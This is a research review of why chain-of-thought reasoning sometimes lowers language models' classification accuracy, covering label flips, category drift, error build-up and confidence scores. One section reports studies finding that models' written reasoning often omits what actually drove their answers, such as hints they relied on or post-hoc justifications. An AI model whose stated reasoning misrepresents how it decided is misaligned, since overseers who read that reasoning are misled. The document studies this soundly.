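Suppose a review reads, "A wonderful cast and the funniest script of the year. The brother's subplot goes nowhere, but who cares? See it twice." A model might go wrong in four steps:

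1. It writes that the reviewer praises the cast and the script.
2. It adds that the reviewer criticises the subplot.
3. It concludes that the review is mixed.
4. It has to choose "positive" or "negative", and "mixed" gives it little reason to prefer either.

The first two steps are true, but they leave out how little the subplot mattered to the reviewer. A model that relies on these steps therefore misses the most useful fact in the review.

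The same process should work in reverse, so that a scathing review that praises the music is sometimes labelled positive. If reasoning only pushed labels towards "negative", a general change in how the model labels reviews would explain it better. A more direct test would delete the sentence about the subplot from the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the label were still negative, the subplot probably wasn't the cause.

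Huang and Wang give no counts and quote none of the reasoning, so this evidence is anecdotal. Turning on thinking mode barely changed their scores on film reviews, which suggests that such flips are rare or that corrections offset them. One example from Guo and colleagues shows the opposite effect. A reviewer praised a film for being less "cloying or preachy" than similar Christian films. The model labelled this negative when it answered directly, perhaps because of those two words, but positive when it used chain-of-thought.

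### Drift to a neighbouring category

Guo and colleagues also describe "category drift", in which a model's reasoning shifts to a less relevant part of a text and the model chooses its label based on that part. One of their examples is a news story about a Supreme Court case on whether American states may stop people from buying wine directly from out-of-state suppliers. The story is labelled "Business" in the dataset, and the model chose that label when it answered directly. It chose "World" when it used graph of thought, which merges several lines of reasoning.

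The paper prints the labels but not the reasoning, so we can only guess at the steps in between. The model might have written one note about the wine trade, one about the powers of the states and one about the court. When it merged them, it might have chosen "World" over "Business" because two of the three concerned law and government. All three notes would be accurate, but the model would have counted the topics the story mentions instead of judging what it is mainly about.

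The same shift can also be correct. In another story, a broadcaster gave Republican committees in California free air time worth $325,000. The model labeled it "Business" when it answered directly and "World" after collecting separate cues from the text. The dataset's label is "World", so attention to the story's political setting helped here, though it hurt in the previous example.

The examples from question classification are just as mixed. Reasoning corrected the label for "What is the deepest lake in the US?" from "entity" to "location", but wrongly changed "location" to "entity" for a question about which American river people call the Big Muddy. For "Who was Abraham Lincoln?", it changed "human" to "description". This is an error according to the dataset's labels, although a good answer would describe Lincoln.

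Guo and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and any two imperfect methods will disagree on some items. They also ran the models at a high temperature, so some labels would change between two runs of the same prompt. Real drift should produce a consistent pattern. For example, many more stories should move from "Business" to "World" than the other way, and more should make that move than between two direct runs. Nobody has reported such a count. Plain chain-of-thought improved news classification for most of the models, so any drift was usually smaller than the gains.

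### Poor rules and distant examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied tasks in which the prompt contains input-output pairs that all follow the same rule, and the model must work out the rule and give the output for a new input. Few-shot classification has the same structure, with labels as outputs, but the outputs in this study were mostly grids, lists of numbers or strings of words.

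The study tested 16 models, including Mistral 7B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, on 8,594 items from nine datasets. Both prompts contained the same examples, which included no reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to reason before answering. The table shows average accuracy.

| Dataset | What the model transforms | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
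| ARC | Grids of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| MiniARC | Small grids | 17.1 | 10.4 | −6.8 |
| 1D-ARC | Single rows of symbols | 41.3 | 34.9 | −6.4 |
| SCAN | Commands into actions | 62.8 | 60.0 | −2.8 |
| MiniSCAN | Invented words | 20.9 | 17.2 | −3.7 |
| COGS | Sentences into a formal language | 19.7 | 14.9 | −4.9 |
| SALT | English into an invented language | 37.7 | 34.2 | −3.6 |
| List Function | Lists of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 | −5.8 |
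| RAVEN | Rows with a missing symbol | 17.3 | 7.4 | −9.9 |

Direct answering scored higher in 126 of the 142 model-dataset pairs. Its average lead was 5.1 points over chain-of-thought and 9.6 over tree of thought. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of examples from 3 to 15 on two datasets, and the lead over chain-of-thought grew as they added more. A few drops, such as Gemma 2 27B's from 16.6% to 1.1% on RAVEN, are so steep that unusable output may have contributed.

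**Poor rules.** Zheng and colleagues gave six models two tasks on List Function and MiniSCAN: stating the rule behind the examples, and applying the correct rule to a new input. The models were consistently worse at stating the rule than at applying it. On MiniSCAN, they succeeded at both tasks on only 5.3% of the items, yet they got 16.7% right with ordinary chain-of-thought. So at least two-thirds of those correct answers must have come on items where the model failed one or both tasks.

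In one example, the prompt included pairs such as [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] → [53, 73], and the rule was to keep everything after the first zero. Given [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], Llama 3.1 405B wrote a complicated rule about numbers that are larger than the next one. When run as a program, this rule returns [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model answered [53, 40, 93], which is correct.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's answer depends on both an explicit and an implicit process. In the explicit process, the model states a rule and applies it. In the implicit process, it continues the pattern without stating it, as in direct answering. They argue that chain-of-thought does worse because bad rules interfere with the implicit process.

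To estimate each contribution, they looked at the items that chain-of-thought got right. Cases where direct answering was right but the stated rule was wrong outnumbered the reverse by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because direct answers may simply be more accurate overall than stated rules, and a match between the chain-of-thought answer and the direct answer doesn't prove that the same process produced both.

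**Distance from the examples.** Reasoning also puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, which may make the pattern harder to continue. Zheng and colleagues tested this without any reasoning by having models recite one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or count down from numbers between 50 and 400 before answering. This filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens.

Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, except when counting down on COGS, where some models refused to write out the longer lists. But on MiniARC and COGS, models that wrote filler still did better than models that reasoned, even when the filler was longer. Distance can't explain the whole loss, so the content of the reasoning seems to have reduced accuracy further. Reciting poetry in the middle of a puzzle may itself be distracting, so the test may overstate the effect of distance.

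In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed any final answer from the model's reasoning and moved the reasoning in front of the examples. Accuracy rose well above that of ordinary chain-of-thought but stayed below that of direct answering. They take this as evidence that distance between the examples and the answer hurts accuracy, since the examples were again next to the answer. But the move also put the reasoning further from the answer, which alone could have helped if the reasoning was bad.

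Training a model to reason seems to remove much of the problem. On MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% when answering directly and only 12.8% with chain-of-thought. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model, averaged 26.8%. R1 only matched V3's direct answers and used about 13 times as many tokens, but its result suggests that V3's loss came more from poor reasoning than from the length of the text.

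Distance from the examples can't explain losses in zero-shot classification, including those in the financial news study, because the prompt contains no examples. The evidence on few-shot classification is mixed, since adding examples made reasoning look worse in some comparisons and better in others. Poor rules could contribute to losses in either setting, because a model can invent a bad criterion with or without examples. GPT-4o did something similar when it rejected a valid letter string for being too short.

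### Prior expectations in subjective tasks

A model learns from its training data how people usually label emotions, and what it has learned may outweigh the examples in a prompt. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested whether reasoning could reduce this effect. They used six models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT, on 100 texts labelled with emotions and 100 labelled with moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. A text could have several labels. Experts wrote the reasoning for the examples in the chain-of-thought prompts.

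Chochlakis and colleagues then scrambled the prompt by drawing the example texts, labels and reasoning independently, so a sad text might come with the label "joy" and reasoning about something else. This should change a model's answers a lot if it learns from the examples, but hardly at all if it relies mostly on what it learned in training.

The larger models hardly changed. Their answers with the proper prompt were closer to their answers with the scrambled prompt than to the correct labels. The reasoning also stayed plausible. On the moral texts, Chochlakis and colleagues judged 99% of GPT-4o's reasoning reasonable with proper examples and 81% with scrambled ones. Reasoning improved accuracy little or not at all, except for the smallest model on emotions.

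This is good evidence that the prompt had little influence on these models, but it better explains why reasoning would fail to improve accuracy than why it would reduce it. A model has the same expectations when it answers directly. For accuracy to fall, the reasoning would have to strengthen them, for example by supplying a stock argument for the usual label. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on emotions fell from 0.505 without chain-of-thought to 0.472 with it, and suggests this is because reasoning can amplify a model's biases about emotions. The drop is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

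The test items were few, and the models are now more than two years old. Later in 2024, a follow-up, *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, pointed to the labels as another cause. Datasets usually combine several annotators' judgments into one label. If the annotators have different views, the combined labels may not follow any consistent view that a model could learn from examples.

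More recent results also show larger models gaining less from reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), requiring leading commercial models to reason lowered their macro-F1 on most subjective tasks. Qwen2.5 had mixed results, and the small Mistral-7B improved on every task. Guo and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. The study also trained a model on such tasks with reinforcement learning. The model improved faster without reasoning, and when it did reason, its responses became much shorter after about 70 training steps.

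### A first impression that conflicts with the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens when the reasoning contradicts the model's first guess. To measure that guess, they made models skip their reasoning and answer each question 64 times. On multiple-choice questions, they define conflict as the share of those 64 answers that differ from the one the model gives after reasoning, so if 48 differ, the conflict is 75%.

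They tested DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models on counting letters, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. In the half of the questions with more conflict, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the conflict was large or small, and the extra length came afterwards, which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to harder questions.

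Two interventions on the smallest model support a causal link. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the other tasks, although the gains in mathematics were only one question on one test and three on the other.

The other intervention changed the first impression itself by training the model on statements about particular letter-counting questions. The comparison models received the same kind of training on unrelated statements.

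| Statements in training | Reasoning length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrelated | 356 | 89.5 |
| Wrong answer to the test question | 455 | 83.4 |
| Unrelated (questions with more conflict) | 601 | 67.0 |
| Right answer to the test question | 412 | 76.6 |

In Dang and colleagues' experiments, a wrong first guess made the reasoning longer and the final answer worse. First guesses were poor on these tasks. On one letter-counting set, DeepSeek-R1 got 55.8% right without reasoning and 99.2% with it. In sentiment analysis, the concern is that bad reasoning will overturn a good first guess. The experiments show that conflict between the first guess and the reasoning makes the reasoning longer, but they don't show that reasoning tends to overturn correct guesses.

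Conflict might still explain why the longest outputs in the financial news study had the lowest scores. If reasoning points away from an obvious label, the model may write more and choose a different label from the annotators. This would be easy to check by sampling many direct labels for each sentence. The explanation would fail if outputs were not longer when the final label differed from most of the direct ones.

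### Does the written reasoning affect the label at all?

A model may settle on an answer before it reasons and then write a justification for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies how to detect and steer these early answers. If this is usual, a bad argument that accompanies a wrong label may result from the error rather than cause it.

Plenty of evidence indicates that reasoning text is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, reasoning models mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20% of the time. The survey by Hu and colleagues adds that models can give correct answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and that their self-checking rarely changes the answer. In the study by Chochlakis and colleagues, the label followed from the reasoning only 48% of the time on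 moral texts with scrambled examples, though the mismatch in those examples may have contributed to this.

But reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer and still influence it. A model might fail to mention a hint and also be swayed by its own remark about a weak subplot. The reasoning also doesn't need to change the answer often to explain the losses on classification, because most of them are only a few points. And if models always settled on the label they would have given directly, there would be no flips apart from random ones. Something about the reasoning condition changes labels, whether the content of the text, its length or the instructions that produced it.

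Tests that moved the explanation after the label suggest that the explanation text caused most of the drop in performance in the image classifiers, but that the instructions caused most of GPT-4o's drop on financial news.

Researchers test whether written reasoning influences a model's answer by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answer changes. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a different conclusion and counts an influence if the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, in which each change to the reasoning points to a specific new answer and the model has to give that answer. The stricter standard would be useful with 27 emotion labels, because damaged reasoning might confuse the model into choosing almost any of them.

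A positive result shows that inserted text can change an answer, but not that the model's own reasoning normally does, because the inserted argument may be one the model would never have written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that the text's influence depends on the difficulty of the task, and *Lie to Me* (2026) finds that it also depends on the model. If the influence is weakest on easy tasks, what the model wrote is less likely to explain its errors on simple film reviews.

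*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the internal concepts that five models used when reasoning and when answering directly, and found a large overlap. It then removed the shared concepts to measure how much the answer depended on them. Some of the important ones never appeared in the written reasoning, so a researcher who reads the text to find out why a label flipped may miss the actual reason.

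The five explanations differ in how much they depend on the content of the reasoning. The table lists poor rules and distance separately, although Zheng and colleagues combine them.

| Explanation | Evidence | Must the content affect the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Small flaws gain weight | Reading of outputs, without counts | Yes |
| Category drift | A few printed examples | Yes |
| Poor rules | Separate tests of stating and applying rules | Yes |
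| Distance from examples | Interventions with filler and moved reasoning | No |
| Prior expectations | Intervention with scrambled examples | No, unless reasoning strengthens them |
| Conflict with a first impression | Interventions on the question and the first guess | Only to explain a flip, not longer reasoning |

If the content of the reasoning had no effect on the label, nothing on this list would easily explain the losses in zero-shot classification. Distance matters only when the prompt contains examples, prior expectations are present even without reasoning, and a conflict that never affects the label only wastes tokens. The most likely causes would then be the wording of the instructions and failures in the output format.

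## Do errors build up as reasoning gets longer?

The most common explanation for overthinking is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. This fits classification less well than long calculations, in which one wrong step ruins the result. In classification, a model can often name the right label before it reasons, and much of what it then writes only reconsiders that label. There is also little direct evidence about text classification, because nearly all experiments on the length of reasoning use mathematics, puzzles or exam questions.

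### When every step has to be right

Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, each step fails with probability *e*, and a single failure makes the answer wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance of a right answer is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With a 2% chance of failure per step, this gives 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty.

A model that takes fewer steps has to do more in each one, so the shortest possible reasoning may not be the most accurate, though the formula seems to imply otherwise. For example, adding seven numbers at once is harder than adding two at a time. Splitting a task makes each step easier but adds steps, so accuracy should first rise and then fall as the number of steps grows, a curve researchers call an inverted U.

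Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, worked out where the peak should lie. In their simplest model, a task has *T* additions, the reasoning has *N* steps, and *M* measures how much the model can do in one step. At each step, the model picks the wrong sub-problem with probability σ, which grows with *T*. If it picks the right one, it solves it wrongly with probability *T*/(*NM*). Accuracy is then

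*A*(*N*) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]^*N*,

where α is a constant. Taking more steps reduces the second kind of error, but the first kind can occur at every step, however small. With the invented values σ = 0.01, *T*/*M* = 0.5 and α = 1, accuracy is about 50% with one step, 56% with four, 54% with ten and 37% with fifty. The best number of steps rises with the size of the task and falls as the model gets stronger. Doubling *M* halves it.

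To test this, they trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to add up chains of numbers. A marker in the prompt set how many additions the model should do per step. The table shows the results for problems with 24 additions, and its last column gives the error rate per step that would produce each accuracy under the simple formula.

| Steps | Accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
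| 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 68% | 1.6% |

These lengths cover only the falling part of the curve, but other tests in the study also show the rising part. When the team then rewarded the model for correct answers, it came to use five steps most often.

The last column doesn't fit the theory well. The 24-step solutions have the easiest steps, with one addition each, so their steps should fail least often, but they seem to have failed about twice as often as the steps in the five-step solutions. Chance may explain part of this, since the study typically used 100 questions per setting, but a longer chain may also make each step less reliable.

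Wu, Wang and colleagues also sampled 60 solutions per question from Qwen2.5 models on hard competition mathematics. The best length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than for the longest solutions. But each length group in these comparisons contained different questions, so the longest solutions may have come from the hardest questions.

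### Errors that grow along the chain

On a rival account, later steps fail more often than earlier ones. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, so the model gets worse at recovering the current state of a problem. They model the error rate at step *d* as a starting rate plus an amount proportional to *d*. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free chain then falls to half after about 22 steps, compared with 34 if the rate stayed at 2%.

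Their main test was a puzzle in which the model rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. The number of swaps at which accuracy fell below 50% ranged from 19 to 31 across twelve models.

To test their account against that of Wu, Wang and colleagues, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length. Accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. They argue that it should have risen by at least 5 points if errors came mainly from badly sized steps, but they chose that threshold themselves and trained only one model. Telling the models how many swaps a puzzle needed raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, which exceeds the same threshold.

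The evidence about attention is also incomplete. The researchers estimate that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not measure the process that would have to account for the rest.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show that less reasoning would have helped, because it comes from comparing puzzles that needed different numbers of swaps, and models naturally do worse on harder puzzles. When a prompt encouraged the models to reason longer about the same puzzles, accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Guo, Wu and Yiu also limit their theory to tasks that require a model to track an exact state, which labelling a film review does not.

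The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), by William Tong and Ege Çakar, compares reasoning with direct answers using more than 23 million logic statements. Reasoning helped when a task contained many varied problems of a few steps each. When the problems were alike and each needed a long chain, models that answered directly scored up to 50 points higher. Tong and Çakar also suggest that long reasoning dilutes the information needed for the answer. Most classification tasks look more like the first case, with varied texts and few necessary steps, so this theory gives little reason to expect reasoning to lower accuracy on them.

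### Reconsidering a label

Errors can build up in a long sum because each step needs the result of the one before. Classifying a film review doesn't depend on such a chain. The model may have the right label from the start, and after each later remark, such as a note about a weak subplot, it can keep the label or change it. A change can also correct a wrong label. The formula of Wu, Wang and colleagues doesn't cover this well, because it treats checking and backtracking as just another way to split up a task and treats every error as permanent.

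A calculation that allows for corrections as well as errors fits better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reconsideration makes a right label wrong with probability 0.02 and corrects a wrong one with probability 0.10. If accuracy is *a* before a reconsideration, it is 0.98*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) afterwards.

| Reconsiderations | Easy task | Hard task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 94% | 63% |
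| 5 | 89% | 71% |
| 10 | 87% | 77% |
| 20 | 84% | 82% |

The model is five times as likely to repair a wrong label as to spoil a right one, but accuracy falls on the easy task because it starts with 19 times as many right labels as wrong ones. Accuracy in both columns approaches 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83.3%. In general, if *s* is the chance of spoiling a right label and *r* the chance of repairing a wrong one, reconsideration lowers accuracy that starts above *r*/(*r* + *s*) and raises accuracy that starts below it. Accuracy therefore never falls towards zero, as it would if every step had to be right.

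So a model could reason equally well on two tasks and lose accuracy only on the easier one. The same arithmetic applies to the film reviews on which thinking mode barely changed the scores. For accuracy to stay at 97%, either hardly any labels change or a wrong label is about 32 times as likely to change as a right one, so the models can't have been wavering at random.

Real rates vary from item to item, which can greatly change the result. If the spoiling rate averages 2%, for example, one in ten right labels might have a 20% chance of changing at every step while the other nine never change. The loss would then soon level off, however long the model reasoned. Reconsiderations also influence each other, since a model that has just argued for "negative" may repeat the argument in the next paragraph. Nobody appears to have measured these rates step by step for text classification.

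### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues made the closest measurements. They cut a model's reasoning after each step, using line breaks to separate steps, and forced an answer by adding a sentence saying that the model had suddenly found it. They then looked for the earliest cut at which the answer was right. Their estimates of this point ranked the questions in much the same order when they changed the random seed, the wording of the added sentence or the separate model that extracted the answers.

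They tested five models on questions about images and two on text alone. The table shows a selection. AI2D contains questions about science diagrams, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. "Best stop" is the accuracy the model would have had if it had stopped at its first right answer. The last column is the share of questions on which the model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

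| Questions and model | No reasoning (%) | Full reasoning (%) | Best stop (%) | Right answer lost (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI2D, DualMind-VLM | 82.9 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 3.9 |
| AI2D, R1-VL | 79.6 | 80.3 | 88.1 | 7.8 |
| GPQA, Qwen3 | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| GPQA, InternS1 | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025, InternS1 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

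Reasoning raised accuracy in every row, even though models often reached a right answer and then lost it. Qwen3 did this on more than a fifth of the GPQA questions but still finished almost 19 points above its score without reasoning. No real system could reach the "best stop" score, because knowing where to stop requires knowing the answer. That score also includes lucky guesses, since Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, and each step gave it another try at a multiple-choice question.

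The diagram questions are probably the best guide to an easy classification task. The models answered about 80% of them correctly without reasoning, and reasoning changed the score by roughly a point or less. But on 4% to 8% of the questions, each model was right without reasoning and wrong with it.

Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost fewer right answers on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. They suggest that a list of options gives the model something to check its answer against, whereas open-ended reasoning can wander further. Classification is closer to multiple choice because its labels are fixed. But the study pooled questions from different datasets, so the free-form ones may also have been harder.

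Stopping the reasoning early lowered accuracy. Stopping a model as soon as its answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps cut the length to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%. An early stop can prevent the model from correcting a mistake that it would have fixed later.

They also report that the share of lost answers rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Together, these figures would mean that the model reached the right answer at some point on 82.7% of the questions with the rule, compared with 76.6% under full reasoning, even though stopping early can only remove chances to be right. The rise may be an artefact, but the fall in accuracy is enough to show that the rule didn't help.

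Finally, they had another model sort 4,842 of these failures by cause. Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any dataset. Most failures came from misreading the image or from a lapse in logic. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched its answer to herring, although herring would increase according to its own explanation. This looks much more like a bad reconsideration than an accumulation of small calculation errors, so the finding may carry over to classification, although the study did not test text classification.

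### Why long reasoning and wrong answers go together

Many studies have found that wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning, and the survey by Hu and colleagues lists several that report an inverted U between length and accuracy. Such a pattern can appear even if length has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model writes 50 words about each easy review and labels 95% of them correctly, and writes 200 words about each hard review and labels 70% of them correctly. Its long answers are wrong six times as often as its short ones, but cutting them to 50 words might not correct any labels.

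This problem affects both of the length results that come from observing classifiers. In the first, the longest outputs about financial news had the lowest scores. The second comes from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a claim. The study divided the test items into ten groups by reasoning length and found that accuracy was highest in the middle groups. The model accepted too many claims when its reasoning was very short, often because the claim and the document shared some words, and rejected too many when its reasoning was very long. *ThinknCheck* describes length as a symptom, because claims that require more evidence also lead to longer reasoning.

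*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts at the same mathematics question, which controls for differences between questions. Choosing the attempt with the shortest reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random attempt, depending on the model, while choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adjusted for the usual reasoning length on each competition problem, and accuracy still rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer.

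Even this doesn't show that length causes errors. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong and the model is trying to recover. *Critical Thinking* (2025), which found a best length for each combination of task and model, suggests that longer reasoning may reflect backtracking and wrong turns. Caldarella and colleagues found that once a model had reached a right answer, the chance that it was still right about 100 steps later was only around 20%. But most of their image questions led to far shorter reasoning, so the runs that lasted that long were probably the ones where the model was having difficulty.

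Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They sampled many answers to each mathematics question and paired a short answer with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. For 13 reasoning models, the longer answers were only half a point less accurate. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they were 1.9 points more accurate. In one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before this matching and about zero after it.

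They also looked at what the extra text contained. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference to which answer was right, but checking a result was more common when the longer answer was right and the shorter one wrong.

This is good evidence that extra words do little harm by themselves. It doesn't show whether changing views is harmful, because requiring both answers to follow the same plan removes most cases in which a model does so, and those cases are the ones that matter in classification.

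### Changing the length directly

A better way to test whether length matters is to vary it on the same questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* trained models to reason at different lengths. Accuracy was highest at a middle length in both mathematics and programming, but a model's most common answer over repeated attempts kept getting more accurate as the reasoning got longer. Long reasoning seems to have made single attempts less consistent without pulling the model towards a particular wrong answer. If the same is true of a classifier, a vote among several long attempts might recover correct labels that single attempts miss.

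Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, shortened reasoning with a prompt that told models to check whether the question was complete and then answer in as few tokens as possible. On GSM8K-Zero, a set of very easy questions, this raised the accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek model from 72.9% to 89.6%, although its answers became only 19% shorter. Qwen3-32B's answers became 71% shorter, but its accuracy rose by one point. The gain therefore didn't depend on how much shorter the answers became, and the instruction to check the question may have mattered more.

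The experiments closest to classification concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the hardest set, HiToM, the model reads a story in which people move an object and leave the room. It must then say where the object is, where one person thinks it is, or where one person thinks another thinks it is, and so on, up to four levels of belief.

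On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made little difference on the other two sets. With open models, Gong and colleagues cut off the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and made the model answer. A limit of 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HiToM from 48.1% to 70.6%, compared with 55.8% with thinking off. They picked the best limit using the same test questions, so this probably overestimates the gain somewhat.

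Unfinished answers might explain these results, but harder questions can't, since the questions stayed the same. Where possible, Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them may be outputs that stopped before the model gave an answer. If so, forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would help mainly by ensuring that the model gave one. The limit could also have hurt o3 at high effort, if hidden reasoning counted towards the 2,048 tokens. Counting the outputs without an answer would show how much of the lost accuracy came from outputs being cut off.

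Removing the list of options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on HiToM from 54.9% to 69.1%, an effect in the opposite direction from the one Caldarella and colleagues found. Qwen3-8B also improved without the options when it reasoned, but it did worse without them when thinking was off. Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often went through the options for reasons to choose one instead of working out the answer from the story. A classifier that sees its labels before it reasons might do the same. Hiding the options until the end of the reasoning helped on HiToM but not on the other two sets, where several answers could be reasonable and the model's own answer might match none of the options.

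The study also gives enough detail to estimate how often reasoning made correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. This table compares Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on, using the reported accuracies and the number of questions the model answered correctly in both settings. The figures imply 240 questions per level.

| Levels of belief | Right with thinking off | Spoiled by thinking | Repaired by thinking |
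|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 233 | 0 of 233 (0%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| 1 | 151 | 16 of 151 (11%) | 51 of 89 (57%) |
| 2 | 131 | 44 of 131 (34%) | 57 of 109 (52%) |
| 4 | 97 | 39 of 97 (40%) | 49 of 143 (34%) |

These rates cover the whole reasoning rather than a single reconsideration, and some of the answers counted as changed from right to wrong may be unfinished. Still, they show that assuming fixed rates can be misleading. As the questions got harder, the model changed more of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected fewer of its wrong answers. It lost no accuracy on the easiest questions, where the invented example predicts the greatest harm, and gained only about 4 points on the hardest.

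The few text classification experiments that varied the amount of reasoning show no sign that more is worse. Asking for long reasoning about financial news usually gave better scores than asking for short reasoning. In the comparison of nine models on five classification datasets, the large models did better with long reasoning than with ordinary chain-of-thought on four datasets. Both experiments also changed the instructions, so they can't isolate the effect of length, but they make a steady build-up of errors an unlikely explanation for the losses on these tasks.

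## What does reasoning do to confidence scores and false alarms?

Reasoning can raise a classifier's accuracy and still make it less useful. Many classifiers give a label and a score, such as a 0.93 probability that a message is harmful. Operators who want few false alarms act only on the highest scores. In experiments on safety filters and hallucination detectors, reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, and the classifiers caught fewer bad items when false alarms had to be rare. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning also makes models overconfident, partly because they have measured different things.

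### Thresholds and false alarms

A threshold is the score above which a classifier flags an item. For a classifier that detects harmful messages, recall is the share of harmful messages it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but usually reduces recall too.

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that reasons first catches 90 harmful messages and wrongly flags 500 harmless ones. A classifier that answers directly catches only 85 and wrongly flags 1,000.

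Now the operator caps the false positive rate at 1%, or 100 false alarms. If the reasoning classifier gives a score of 1 to everything it flags and 0 to everything else, no threshold can separate its 90 correct flags from its 500 false alarms. The operator can do no better than keep a random fifth of its flags, which catches about 18 harmful messages. The direct classifier's scores are more spread out, and raising its threshold to 0.9 leaves 45 harmful and 100 harmless messages flagged.

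| | Reasoning | Direct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages caught, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 85 |
| False alarms, threshold 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Harmful messages caught, false alarms capped at 1% | 18 | 45 |

### Why a single chain of thought gives extreme scores

If a model could write every possible reasoning *z* about a message *x*, its overall probability for a label *y* would be

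p(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*z* p(*z* | *x*) p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

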